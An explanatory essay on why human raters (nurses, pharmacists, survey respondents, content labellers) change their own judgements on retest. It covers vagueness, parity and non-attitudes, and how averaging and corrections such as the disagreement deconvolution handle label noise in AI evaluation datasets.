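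Nurses who use the Manchester Triage System follow written rules, much as content moderators do. They choose a flowchart for the patient's complaint, then look for the sign that determines the urgency level. In *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System*, de Souza, Chianca and colleagues (2018) had 153 Brazilian nurses apply the system to 28 written cases twice within a year. The nurses' agreement with their own earlier ratings, measured by kappa, was 0.78 for the flowchart and 0.70 for the urgency level, but only 0.57 for the deciding sign. A nurse could therefore choose the same urgency level twice for different reasons, so a repeated label does not prove that the rater is applying a rule in the same way.

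The case descriptions were also better guides to risk than descriptions of real patients usually are. Three experts had started with 40 cases and kept only the 28 whose descriptions they all considered highly accurate guides to the risk level.

An average can stay stable even when individual ratings change. *A reliability study of the rapid emergency triage and treatment system* had 19 nurses rate 20 written cases involving children, and 12 nurses rate them in a second wave. The average rating rose by only 0.04 of a level. That rules out a general shift towards more or less urgent ratings, but individual changes could have cancelled out.

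### What makes clinicians more consistent

Merging categories can substantially raise measured agreement. In *Inter- and intra-rater reliability for classification of medication related events*, three reviewers rated how seriously drugs had injured children in hospital. Agreement on a seven-point scale was poor, with kappas between 0.06 and 0.34 depending on the category. When the researchers collapsed the scale into "serious" and "not serious", kappa rose to 0.50. The reviewers' judgements had not changed, but the researchers had stopped counting small differences and could no longer distinguish a serious injury from a fatal one.

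A more structured tool made no such difference in the Bath study. Judges using the new tool estimated the probability of each of five levels of harm, from which it calculated a score from 0 to 10, whereas with the older scale they gave a score directly. Most judges (59%) preferred the new tool, but both required at least three judges, and the two sets of scores were almost interchangeable (R² = 0.99).

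The German pharmacists had originally trained themselves from written materials, so Berger and colleagues made an instructional video with worked examples. Afterwards, agreement on clinical importance was 0.54, compared with 0.48 before, but agreement on the other two CLEO dimensions (costs and effects on hospital organisation) was lower. Only 27 volunteers took part in this second round, and Berger and colleagues conclude that the video had no measurable effect. Nobody measured whether the video made individual pharmacists more consistent with themselves.

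Three pharmacists in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* had more intensive training. They classified the same patient records, discussed their differences, and began the actual classification only once they agreed well. Their kappas for error severity were at least 0.76 at that point and 1.0 a year later. We can't calculate how much the training improved agreement because there is no figure from before it. Three colleagues are also much easier to align than pharmacists from dozens of hospitals, and these three had to match the judgement of the most experienced among them.

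Joint review can raise agreement a little or a lot. Klein and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which discussion between reviewers raised kappa only from 0.36 to 0.40. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, the kappas for three pairs of reviewers were between 0.14 and 0.33 at first, and between 0.62 and 0.76 after they re-rated cases. If the reviewers knew where they had disagreed, some of that rise came from compromise, and we shouldn't expect the same pairs to agree as well on new cases.

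Experience may make people more consistent with themselves without making them agree more with one another. Brazilian nurses with one to five years' experience of risk classification agreed with their own earlier urgency ratings with a kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.62 for those with less than a year. But German pharmacists with at least ten years' experience agreed with one another slightly less than the full group did (0.42 against 0.48). The professions and tasks differ, so the contrast is only suggestive.

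Hardly any of these studies tested whether more consistent ratings were also more accurate. De Souza and colleagues compared their nurses' ratings with reference answers, but those answers came from the organisation that teaches the system, so the comparison shows whether the nurses applied the system as taught. In the Bath study, scores from both tools matched what happened to patients, and the new tool was no better than the old one.

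### Judgements that a later fact can check

Some clinical judgements are partly predictions, so they can be checked against outcomes. Jafari-Rouhi, Sardashti and colleagues (2013), in *The Emergency Severity Index, version 4, for pediatric triage*, compared children's triage ratings with whether the children were later admitted or died. If a nurse reads the same written case twice and rates the patient as likely to deteriorate on Monday but unlikely to on Friday, the patient's condition hasn't changed, and one of those predictions is less accurate than the other.

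The Bath study included 15 medication errors whose consequences were known. The judges' average scores separated the categories of outcome without overlap, even though the reliability of a single judge's score was only around 0.6. In Brazil, average scores were also largely in line with the outcomes of 16 such errors. If people's answers varied only because there was nothing to get right, we wouldn't expect their averages to follow the outcomes so closely.

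One patient's outcome is an imperfect check, however. The same overdose can kill a frail patient and leave a healthy one unharmed, so a judge who scored it 8 wasn't necessarily wrong if the patient recovered. Outcomes across many similar cases are a fairer test of a judge's risk estimates.

Outcomes can't settle the evaluative part. Suppose a nurse estimates a 2% chance that a patient is having a heart attack. Outcomes for enough similar patients will eventually show whether 2% is right, but not whether a 2% risk is high enough to move this patient ahead of someone in severe pain. The same is true of severity, since no later test result can establish whether a month of severe pain is a worse harm than permanently losing one's sense of smell.

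Instability is therefore weak evidence that a question has no answer, since clinicians also change their responses to questions that have one. But their success with predictions doesn't show that evaluative questions have answers too. To learn which part of a judgement is unstable, researchers could ask clinicians separately for their probabilities and their verdict on whether the risk is acceptable, then repeat both questions. The Bath tool already collects the probabilities. If the verdict changes but the probabilities don't, the clinician's standard has probably changed. If the verdict changes along with the probabilities, the clinician has changed their mind about the facts.

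The same method would suit AI replies about health. Clinicians could judge whether a chatbot stated the correct maximum dose of a painkiller, which is a matter of fact, and whether it should have given that information to someone who had just mentioned suicide, which is partly a value judgement. No clinician in the studies described here rated an AI reply twice, so these studies can't show how stable either judgement would be.

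## When a changed answer means there is no settled answer

Changed answers are as hard to interpret in politics as in medicine. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a survey that asked the same Americans in January and June 1980 how hard their country should try to get along with Russia. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have matched by chance. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.29, similar to the 0.27 for crowdworkers who judged whether texts were offensive. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted contradictory chatbot ratings using the idea of a non-attitude, which comes from the debate over figures like these.

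### No opinion, a badly measured one, or several at once

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most changed answers come from people who have no meaningful opinion on the issue and pick an option almost at random, out of politeness to the interviewer. Zaller and Feldman point out that Converse meant this strong claim to cover only very abstract issues. Later versions allowed opinions to be more or less "crystallized", but nobody could measure crystallisation except by checking whether answers stayed the same, so the term could not explain why some answers changed.

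Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, replied that people do have opinions, but the questions and answer categories are vague. Achen estimated the effect of this vagueness in the main earlier study and attributed nearly all the inconsistency in answers to it. For example, a rater may firmly believe that a joke is a little unkind, but have to decide afresh each time whether "a little unkind" counts as "harmful". The label can then change while the opinion stays the same. Achen calls this measurement error, which doesn't imply that the rater was careless. If Achen is right, clearer questions should produce steadier labels, which fits the high agreement among raters who had a detailed hate speech policy.

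Zaller and Feldman object that this "error" typically makes up half or more of the variation in answers, and that the theory's proponents don't explain what it consists of. They also think that both sides wrongly expect a person to have either a single opinion on an issue or none. On their account, most people hold reasons that point both ways. They answer a question by averaging whichever reasons come to mind, and those they have thought about recently are more likely to do so. One teacher in their survey strongly favoured more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because the government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher had an opinion both times, but a different reason came to mind.

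Suppose that 80% of the reasons a rater might think of favour calling a comment harmful, and that the rater goes with the first one that comes to mind. The rater will say "harmful" 80% of the time, and two answers will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A rater with a fixed opinion and a 20% chance of putting it in the wrong category would produce the same figures. Zaller and Feldman present this as a strength of their account, because it predicts the wide fluctuation around a stable average that measurement-error researchers keep finding. But it also means that we might not be able to tell which account is right, even from a very long record of one person's answers.

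The two accounts differ about what happens when people think harder. If a rater's reasons mostly favor "harmful", considering five reasons and following the majority will lead the rater to say "harmful" 94% of the time, and the share of changed answers will drop from 32% to 11%. If the reasons are evenly split, considering five won't help, because the majority is equally likely to fall on either side. Thinking harder about the comment also won't help much if the rater's opinion is fixed and only the question is vague.

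Zaller and Feldman's most direct evidence is weaker than it looks. They interviewed people twice, a month apart, and counted the reasons they gave on each side of three policy questions. People whose reasons all pointed the same way repeated their answer 87% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% to 59% for those whose reasons were evenly split. But these people gave their reasons after answering, so someone who changed answers by mistake would probably have defended both answers and looked ambivalent. In a second group, people gave their reasons first, and the contrast was smaller (73% to 88%, against 54% to 63%). Zaller and Feldman attribute the smaller contrast to errors in classifying the remarks. The evenly split groups also had only 7 to 16 people per question.

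Experiments on question order provide better evidence. In a Cold War survey, 37% of Americans in one half of the sample said the United States should admit communist reporters. In the other half, 73% said so after interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. Random error would have moved answers in both directions, but these moved mostly in one direction because the first question brought a reason to mind. Zaller and Feldman also cite a study in which an earlier question shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue that mattered to them, but had no effect on the others. Comparisons between separate groups can't show exactly how many individuals would change their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this point about moral questions in *Moral framing effects within subjects*.

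Moral judgements don't seem to change with every passing influence, however. Knobe (2020), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, lists several well-known effects on moral judgement that later studies failed to reproduce, including those of washing one's hands, drinking something disgusting and sitting near hand sanitiser. So if raters construct their harm judgements on the spot, the reasons that a question raises probably matter more than the raters' surroundings.

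### Borderline cases

Converse, Achen, and Zaller and Feldman all attribute changed answers to the person or the survey. Answers may also change because the case itself has no settled answer. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students on two occasions whether each of 540 things belonged to a particular category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and their answers were consistent across the two occasions. They disagreed about things like bookends, and often changed their own answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that everyday categories have no clear boundaries. It is hard to imagine a further fact about bookends that would settle whether they are furniture.

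But a perfectly sharp boundary could produce the same pattern. Hampton, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed these data and found that the chance of a "yes" largely followed a threshold curve, rising as items became more typical of the category. To see how a sharp boundary could lead to such a curve, imagine a rater who calls a comment harmful whenever its severity seems to exceed a fixed cut-off, but who perceives severity with some random error. Then

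chance of "harmful" = Φ((severity − cut-off) / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the error and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. For a comment exactly at the cut-off, the rater will change the label on half of all retests. One σ above the cut-off, this falls to 27%, and two σ above it, to 4%. The changed answers cluster around the boundary although nothing about the boundary is vague.

Another explanation for changed answers is that "harmful" may be a vague word. *Unruly Words* (Raffman, 2013) describes a vague word as one that people can apply in several equally competent ways, even in a fixed context. *Vagueness and Semantic Methodology* (Sainsbury, 2015) highlights Raffman's distinction between cases where a word must apply and cases where it merely may. We have to call a dining chair furniture, but we can choose whether to call bookends furniture. If "harmful" works the same way,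 a rater who calls a sarcastic remark harmful on Monday and harmless on Friday could have used the word correctly both times.

### Vagueness about right and wrong

People are more likely to worry about whether they did something wrong than about whether bookends are furniture. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, imagines a father watching his two-year-old in a park. It is acceptable for him to look away for one second, but not for five minutes. It is hard to believe that looking away becomes wrong at some exact second in between.

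In *Vagueness and moral obligation*, Pruss (2022) sets out four standard views of vague terms that someone who believes in moral facts could try to apply to "obligatory". The first and most drastic is that nothing is ever really obligatory, or that the word is nonsense. The second is that some claims about obligation are neither true nor false. The third is that "obligatory" has many reasonable candidate meanings, and no single one is the meaning. The fourth, epistemicism, is that there is a sharp boundary but we can't know where it is.

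Schoenfield argues that vagueness in language can't explain moral vagueness if moral facts are independent of what we think and say. Suppose a couple are agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. An anthropologist brings them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible", and they work out from it that the word covers their case. This seems an absurd way to settle a moral question, though it might be a sensible way to find out whether a man counts as bald. Schoenfield concludes that any moral vagueness must then lie in morality itself, and would remain even if we knew everything and spoke a perfect language.

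The anthropologist would be more useful to a content moderator, because whether a post breaks a platform's hate speech rule does depend on what the rule's words mean.

Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of epistemicism. As Schoenfield describes the usual version, the boundary of a word like "red" depends so delicately on how everyone uses the word that nobody could work out where it falls. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (2022) extends epistemicism to morality and defends it against recent objections. But if the boundary of "wrong" depends on how people use the word, the anthropologist's data could again settle a moral question, so an epistemicist about morality needs a different explanation of why we can't find the boundary.

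Retests can't show whether epistemicism or indeterminacy is right, because on either view careful people may go on wavering over borderline cases indefinitely. The views differ on whether one of a person's two answers is wrong when they change their answer.

### Can both answers be correct?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that if someone says a surgeon should kill a patient to save five others, and a week later says the surgeon should not, at least one of those answers must be wrong. Unless we have some independent way to tell which one is right, we can't trust either. They compare this with a disagreement between two equally competent people, which many philosophers take as a reason to trust neither. When the same person gives both answers, it is even harder to dismiss one as coming from a less competent judge.

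Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong think this instability causes problems well beyond the dilemmas they studied. Philosophers often test moral theories against verdicts on particular cases, and a bioethicist may have to say which patient should get the only ventilator. A verdict that would have been different a few days later for no good reason is a poor basis for judging a theory or choosing a patient. Intuitionists, who hold that some moral judgements are justified without any argument, often appeal to the reliability of the process that produces them, and instability casts doubt on that reliability. The participants weren't philosophers, who may do better, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite evidence that irrelevant influences affect philosophers' verdicts too.

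On Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's premise, each pair of incompatible verdicts contains at least one error, so if people reverse a share d of their verdicts, at least d/2 of all the answers are wrong. The 14% of ratings that crossed the midpoint in a week therefore imply an error rate of at least 7%, which means people could still be right up to 93% of the time. The true error rate may be far higher, because people can give the same wrong answer twice, but the reversals don't show that it is. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that how reliable judgements should be depends on what is at stake, just as an aeroplane has to be more reliable than a skateboard.

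A defender of indeterminacy can agree that the two verdicts aren't both correct. If it is neither true nor false that the act is wrong, neither verdict is correct, and the person who switched hasn't missed a right answer. Someone who applies Raffman's view to moral words can go further and say that each verdict was acceptable when the person gave it. Schoenfield considers a similar idea from Raffman's earlier work and replies that anyone who believes in independent moral facts will reject it, because seeing an act as permissible at a given moment doesn't make it permissible.

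If there is no fact about whether an act is wrong, then even a person who flatly calls it wrong every time is claiming too much. And indeterminacy can excuse changed answers only about borderline cases. Wen, writing about moral vagueness, notes that many people find it permissible to kill one person to save a billion but not to save five, and locates the vagueness somewhere between. The surgeon's choice is at the "five" end of that range, yet 8% of participants reversed their verdict on it within a week. They moved by an average of 4.55 points on a seven-point scale, although they could have chosen "Neither". Someone who thought the case was borderline would have had little reason to move so far, so these people look more like the teacher who wanted more spending in May and cuts in June.

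### Confidence, persistence and reflection

The explanations can also be true together. Whether an act is wrong may not depend on the rater, so someone can hold a firm view about a case that has no answer, or have no view about a case that has an obvious one. We therefore can't tell from changed answers alone which explanation is right. We also need to look at when people change their answers and what makes them stop changing them.

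If people can recognise cases that have no settled answer, an "unsure" option should make them more consistent, because they can set those cases aside both times. *The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012) tested this with two groups of students. One group answered "true" or "false", while the other could also say that they weren't 100% sure. Both groups answered again a week later. On a measure that allows for the extra option, having an "unsure" option raised consistency from 82% to 90% for general knowledge but made no difference for category membership (82% and 81%).

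A later experiment by Hampton and colleagues included 30 personal beliefs, such as whether the death penalty is wrong, and the extra option didn't help there either. About 5% of answers about beliefs switched from "100% sure" in one direction to "100% sure" in the other, compared with about 1% for general knowledge. Each group had only 22 students, and some of the beliefs were religious rather than moral. Still, the result suggests that how certain raters feel is a poor guide to which of their harm judgements will last.

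Hampton and colleagues see these findings as a problem for epistemicists, who explain borderline cases as ignorance of where the boundary lies, because people seem unaware of what they don't know. Epistemicists can reply that people who can't locate a boundary may also fail to notice that they can't. But the findings are as much of a problem for anyone who expects people to recognise indeterminate cases, because people seem to find it as hard to draw a consistent line between clear and unclear cases as between "yes" and "no".

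Whether a change lasts is also evidence about its cause. People should return to their usual answer after a simple mistake, but those with no opinion don't have one. A constructed answer should last as long as the same reasons come to mind. If the case is indeterminate, people may waver or pick an answer and stick to it. Most of the change in the dilemma study was temporary, which fits all of these explanations.

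We could learn more by asking people to reflect, especially if researchers give them information and arguments and then retest them weeks later. If most of them settle on the same answer, that is some evidence that the question had an answer. If they keep wavering, there may be no answer, but they may also be missing a relevant fact or have equally strong reasons on both sides. People did become more consistent when they reconsidered pairs of equivalent cases, but we don't know whether the improvement lasted.

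### Improving one option slightly

Suppose a doctor can't decide which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients may have equally strong claims, but Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that the options in a hard choice are typically "on a par". This means they can be compared and neither is better, yet they aren't equally good. Chang rejects the idea that ignorance makes such choices hard. The philosopher John Broome instead explains hard comparisons by vagueness. On his view, it would be indeterminate which patient has the stronger claim.

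To find out whether two patients, A and B, are tied, we can make one of them slightly more deserving. Let A+ be the same as patient A, except that A+ would gain an extra month of life from the kidney. If everyone agrees that A+ has a stronger claim than A, then

A+ > A and A = B, therefore A+ > B

A slight improvement to A must therefore break an exact tie. It should also break a near-tie, unless B was ahead by more than a month's worth. But if A and B are on a par, the improved option, A+, may also be on a par with B, and the doctor could reasonably remain undecided.

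Noise in people's comparisons makes this test hard to run. If A and B are exactly tied, and the improvement is a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise, people will choose A+ over B only 54% of the time. It would take about 1,200 choices to distinguish that reliably from 50%. A researcher who tried this with 50 people would probably find no effect and might wrongly conclude that the patients were on a par. A better test would increase the improvement in steps. If the patients are tied, the share of people choosing A+ should start rising straight away and reach 84% when the improvement is one standard deviation of the noise. If they are on a par, a range of improvements should make little difference to that share.

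The kidney studies can't show which of these happens. Their repeated pairs stayed the same, and the researchers fitted people's choices with a statistical model in which even the smallest improvement changes the odds. Someone who has to choose between two patients they see as on a par might also always pick A to be consistent. A better experiment would therefore let people say that the two are equal, or that neither has the stronger claim.

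The same test would work for chatbot replies. Researchers could take two replies that raters find hard to choose between, both answering a question about drug doses, and add the correct number for a poisons helpline to one of them. If raters agree that this makes the reply safer than it was but remain just as divided between the two, the original replies probably weren't tied.

That still wouldn't show that the two replies were on a par. If it is vague which one is safer, adding a helpline number to one of them may not make it definite. And if one is safer but nobody can tell which, it may be so much safer that adding a number to the other doesn't change which is safer. The test can rule out a near-tie, but parity, vagueness and ignorance all remain possible.

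| What to look at | Badly measured opinion | No opinion | Constructed answer | No answer, or an unknowable one | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close cases | Most changes near the person's cut-off | Changes on easy and close cases alike | Most changes where reasons conflict | Most changes on borderline cases | Kidney choices were 99% stable on easy pairs and about 86% on controversial ones |
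| Confidence | Can be high both times | Low, if people are candid | Can be high both times | Low, if people recognise such cases | Being "100% sure" didn't make beliefs steadier |
| Persistence | People return to their usual answer | There is no usual answer | Lasts while the same reasons come to mind | People may waver or pick a side | Most change in dilemma ratings was temporary |
| Reflection | Helps little unless the question becomes clearer | May produce an opinion | Helps if the reasons lean one way | Wavering may continue | People removed 46% of inconsistencies, but nobody retested them later |
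| Slight improvement to one option | Breaks a near-tie | Little effect | Breaks a near-tie if people notice it | May make no difference | None of these studies tested it |

The first row has the best evidence. That evidence counts against the idea that people generally have no opinion, because they would then have changed their answers on the easy kidney pairs too. It does little to distinguish between the other explanations, which all predict more changes in close cases.

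## What averaging and statistical correction remove

Developers rarely find out why a rater's answers changed. They usually treat the changes as noise and try to remove it by averaging several answers or by estimating the amount of noise and correcting for it. These methods work well when raters have settled views and depart from them at random, but worst on borderline cases, where a rater may have no settled view to recover.

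### Averaging one person's answers

Random errors partly cancel because some are too high and others too low. If the errors in k answers are independent and equally large, the error in their average has 1/k of the variance of the error in a single answer. Averaging leaves the rater's stable view intact, because that is the same every time. If r is the share of variation in single ratings that comes from stable views, the share for an average of k ratings is

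r / (r + (1 − r) / k)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which is equivalent to the one for the reliability of several clinicians' average score. Ratings of sacrificial dilemmas a week apart correlated at 0.66, so averaging two occasions should raise reliability to 0.66 / 0.83 = 0.80, and averaging four to 0.66 / 0.745 = 0.89. Reaching 0.95 would take ten occasions.

Averaging a person's repeated ratings gives a more reliable number, but not always a better description of what they think. Someone who rates a dilemma 2 one week and 6 the next has an average of 4, which meant "Neither" on that scale, though they never chose it. That average is a good summary if they lean neither way and their ratings are noisy, but it hides the conflict if they see strong reasons on both sides and different reasons come to mind each week.

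### A second answer or a second person?

Asking the same person again reduces only occasion noise, while asking someone else also reduces the effect of the first person's severity and personal views. For the Swiss pharmacists who rated changes to prescriptions, occasion noise made up about 0.24 of the variation and lasting differences between pharmacists about 0.13. As an estimate of the rating that pharmacists in general would give, a single rating therefore has an error variance of 0.37. Averaging it with a second rating from the same pharmacist lowers this to 0.13 + 0.12 = 0.25, and averaging it with a colleague's rating lowers it to 0.19. With one rating from each of three pharmacists it is 0.12, whereas repeat ratings from one pharmacist could never bring it below 0.13. But if we want to know what one particular pharmacist thinks, we need repeat ratings from that pharmacist.

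The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested repeated guesses on questions with known answers, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. After eight questions, they unexpectedly asked people for a second, different guess at each. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, give the average squared errors from that experiment:

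| Second guess | Error of first guess | Error of second guess | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Three weeks later | 542 | 610 | 447 |

Averaging the two guesses reduced the error of the first by 8% when the second came immediately and by 18% when it came three weeks later. If the errors had been independent, the average would have had an error of only about 298 in the immediate group and 288 in the delayed group. The table implies that the errors in the two guesses had a correlation of roughly 0.70 in the immediate group and 0.55 in the delayed group. Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Belgian students and again found that averaging helped in both conditions.

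Forgetting probably explains much of the benefit of waiting. Herzog (2014) describes an experiment by Stroop in which people ranked weights that looked identical, so they couldn't remember their earlier rankings. Averaging one person's repeated rankings improved accuracy as much as averaging different people's rankings. But people are unlikely to have the kind of lasting personal opinions about weights that they have about insults to religion.

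Training can remove the benefit of asking the same person more than once. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, had people estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. Averaging a person's own estimates helped at first. After 12 practice trials with feedback, people gave nearly the same estimate each time, and only averaging across people still helped. The same may be true of well-trained content labellers, in which case a developer would learn more from asking a new labeller than from asking the same one again.

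Unlike answers to the knowledge questions, moral judgements can't be checked against a known figure, so the nearest test is consistency. In *Fallible but improvable*, people became more consistent when they judged morally equivalent cases again. The experiment didn't test averaging, but if people's second answers are better considered than their first, averaging the two loses part of the improvement. On the knowledge questions, by contrast, second guesses were worse than first ones.

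Another option is to predict other people's views. *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste* had people evaluate an item twice, first by their own preference and then by their estimate of public opinion. The average of the two predicted other people's satisfaction better. Raters could do the same for harm if a developer wanted to predict how the public would judge a reply, but the developer would learn little about the rater's own view from the result.

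### Why a larger panel still gets the share wrong

Averaging has a further limit when the answers are yes or no. Suppose 80% of people hold that a post is harmful, and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 15% of the time. On a given day, the share who call it harmful is

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71

The flips don't cancel, because four times as many people can flip from "harmful" to "harmless" as the other way. A panel of a million people would still give 71% "harmful" instead of 80%. Noise also makes people seem more divided than they are. Two people's usual answers match 68% of the time (0.80² + 0.20²), but their answers on a given day match only 59% of the time (0.71² + 0.29²).

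A majority of a million people would still vote "harmful", but most developers use small panels. With three people, the chance that the majority votes "harmless" is about 10% when everyone gives their usual answer and 20% when they flip their answers at this rate.

If we know the flip rate, p, we can undo the damage:

true share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p) = (0.71 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.80

### The disagreement deconvolution

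Gordon and colleagues built this calculation into the disagreement deconvolution, a method for scoring classifiers. The method estimates each rater's primary label, the one they would give most often, and then calculates how many raters would agree with the classifier.

Gordon and colleagues' main example is a collection of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, in which several people labelled each comment as toxic or not. It includes about 100,000 repeated labels, but few people labelled the same comment more than twice. The researchers therefore grouped comments by the share of raters who had called them toxic and estimated one flip rate per group. For comments that 55% to 60% of raters had called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 17.6%.

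They then corrected each comment's labels. If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, correcting for a flip rate of 17.6% raises the estimated toxic share from 60% to 65%. When the flip rate is larger than the minority's share, the corrected minority share would be negative, so the method sets it to zero and treats the raters as unanimous. Finally, they drew ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and used these as the new test set.

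Many datasets have no repeated labels, so Gordon and colleagues estimated flip rates using a technique from recommender systems that predicts a person's label from the labels of people with similar labelling habits. A perfect predictor of primary labels would be wrong only when someone flipped, so its error rate would equal the flip rate. A real predictor also fails when someone has a steady but unusual opinion, and the method counts that opinion as noise. On the Jigsaw comments, the method gave an average flip rate of 16.3%, compared with 12.2% from actual repeats. On a dataset of adult web pages, the figures were 22.6% and 5.4%.

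Gordon and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier whose ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726 after the correction. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's answer scores 1 against majority labels but 0.734 after the correction, because many raters disagree with the majority. The best-known result, a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, compares this imaginary classifier's corrected score with the 0.95 that the best published model had scored against majority labels.

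The method attributes most of this drop to real differences of opinion between raters, rather than to people changing their answers. The imaginary classifier scored 0.697 against every rater's original label, noise included. Removing the estimated noise raised the score to 0.734, which closes only about an eighth of the gap to a perfect score.

The limit of 0.734 applies only to classifiers that answer yes or no, though Gordon and colleagues describe it as the highest score any classifier could reach. A classifier that rated each comment by the share of people who consider it toxic could rank the comments better and score higher. Gordon and colleagues judge yes-or-no answers because a platform must either remove a comment or leave it up.

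The correction could be checked on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, with the person's most frequent answer treated as the primary label. Scores based on one label per person differed from scores based on these primary labels. The correction closed 27% of that gap for accuracy and 36% for ROC AUC, so most of the gap remained on both measures.

### When errors share a direction or a cause

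The correction assumes that flips are equally likely in both directions. Suppose instead that 80% of people consider a post harmful but mistakenly rate it harmless 15% of the time, while the other 20% always rate it harmless. On a given day, 68% will call it harmful. Raters will contradict themselves in 20.4% of repeats, which the formula converts to a flip rate of 11.5%, and the corrected share will be 73% instead of 80%. If inconsistent raters do lean towards leniency, the correction would understate harm in the same way.

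An error with a lasting cause is harder still to detect. If a confusing guideline leads people to overlook the same kind of threat every time, they will repeat the mistake on the retest and it will look like a firm opinion. Hiring more people won't remove it either. When errors with variance σ² have a correlation of ρ between raters, the error in the average of n raters has a variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

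With ρ at 0.2, a hundred raters give a variance of 0.208σ², about the same as five raters whose errors are independent.

### When some items are noisier than others

Items grouped by how much raters disagree can still have different flip rates. For example, 71% of raters might call each of two posts harmful. If nobody ever flips on the first post, its true share is 71%. If everyone flips 25% of the time on the second, its true share is (0.71 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 92%. The method puts both posts in one group, calculates a joint flip rate of 10.5%, and gives each a corrected share of 77%, which overstates agreement about the first post and understates it about the second.

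An average flip rate can hide wide variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly asked two AI models to choose the better of two answers across 29 tasks. Each had a mean flip rate of about 14%, but the medians were 4% and 6%. The models were perfectly consistent on many tasks and close to random on others. Human judges of controversial kidney pairs were similarly uneven.

### When a person has no primary label

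The correction can't handle a rater who would call a post harmful half the time, because that rater has no most frequent answer to recover. Two rounds of labels aren't enough to reveal this problem. The table compares two hypothetical groups of raters. In Group A, every rater has a primary label and gives the other label 15% of the time. In Group B, about half the raters always give the same label, and the rest choose at random.

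| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Views on the post | 80% lean towards "harmful", 20% towards "harmless" | 45.5% firmly "harmful", 3.5% firmly "harmless", 51% undecided |
| Call it harmful on a given day | 71% | 71% |
| Give the same label twice | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Two raters agree | 59% | 59% |
| Corrected share for "harmful" | 80% | 80% |
| Give the same label ten times | 20% | 49% |

The corrected figure of 80% is right for Group A but too high for Group B, where only 45.5% of people believe the post is harmful and most of the others have no settled answer. If the post is a borderline case, with no fact about whether it is harmful enough to count, Group B's wavering is some of the best evidence of that, and the correction removes it. The two groups are easy to tell apart only if each person answers many times.

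Three answers aren't enough to show that a person has no primary label. Someone who chose between two labels by tossing a coin would always give one of them more often across three answers, and on average only 25% of their answers would differ from that label. The check on repeated Jigsaw labels would therefore have given this person a primary label and a moderate flip rate.

Statistical correction and averaging also work poorly when people lean only slightly one way. If 80% lean towards "harmful" but everyone flips 45% of the time, 53% will say "harmful" on a given day. The correction divides by 1 − 2p, where p is the flip rate. Here that is only 0.10, so an error of two percentage points in the 53% becomes an error of 20 points in the result. Taking the majority of three answers reduces a 15% flip rate to 6%, but a 45% flip rate only to 43%.

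Gordon and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty, giving the example of a fact checker whose verdict on an article depends on which part the checker focuses on. The checker might accept either verdict, but the method credits a classifier only for matching the more frequent one.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (October 2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when people must choose between two options and split evenly, one anonymous answer per person can't show why, however many people answer. There may be two firm camps, everyone may lean neither way and answer at random, or nobody may have a preference, which the forced choice hides. The paper also proves that repeated answers from the same people reveal how much of the disagreement lasts, that an option to abstain reveals how many have no preference, and that measuring both takes both kinds of data.

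The proof assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent once we allow for their stable outlook, and that people abstain exactly when they have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on simulated data that met these assumptions. Real people may not use an "unsure" option this way. In the experiments by Hampton and colleagues, offering one didn't make answers about personal beliefs more consistent. An abstention can also mean a tie, a refusal or two options the person can't compare, so it doesn't by itself show that a case is indeterminate.

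### Letting annotators judge their earlier labels

Some newer methods find errors by having annotators explain and review their labels, instead of inferring the errors from statistics. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 500 pairs of sentences. They could choose several labels for each pair and had to give a reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own reason for it.

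The annotators upheld 88.6% of their own 1,933 explanations. Their agreement with each other, measured on a scale similar to kappa, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed labels that annotators had given but later rejected. Keeping only labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised agreement to 0.69, though this filter favours popular answers.

The annotators didn't label the sentences again, so the 88.6% doesn't measure within-person agreement. Someone can accept that a reason makes sense and still choose a different label the second time. The method also treats the later judgement as the better one, although a person may reject a good label just because a colleague's explanation was more persuasive.

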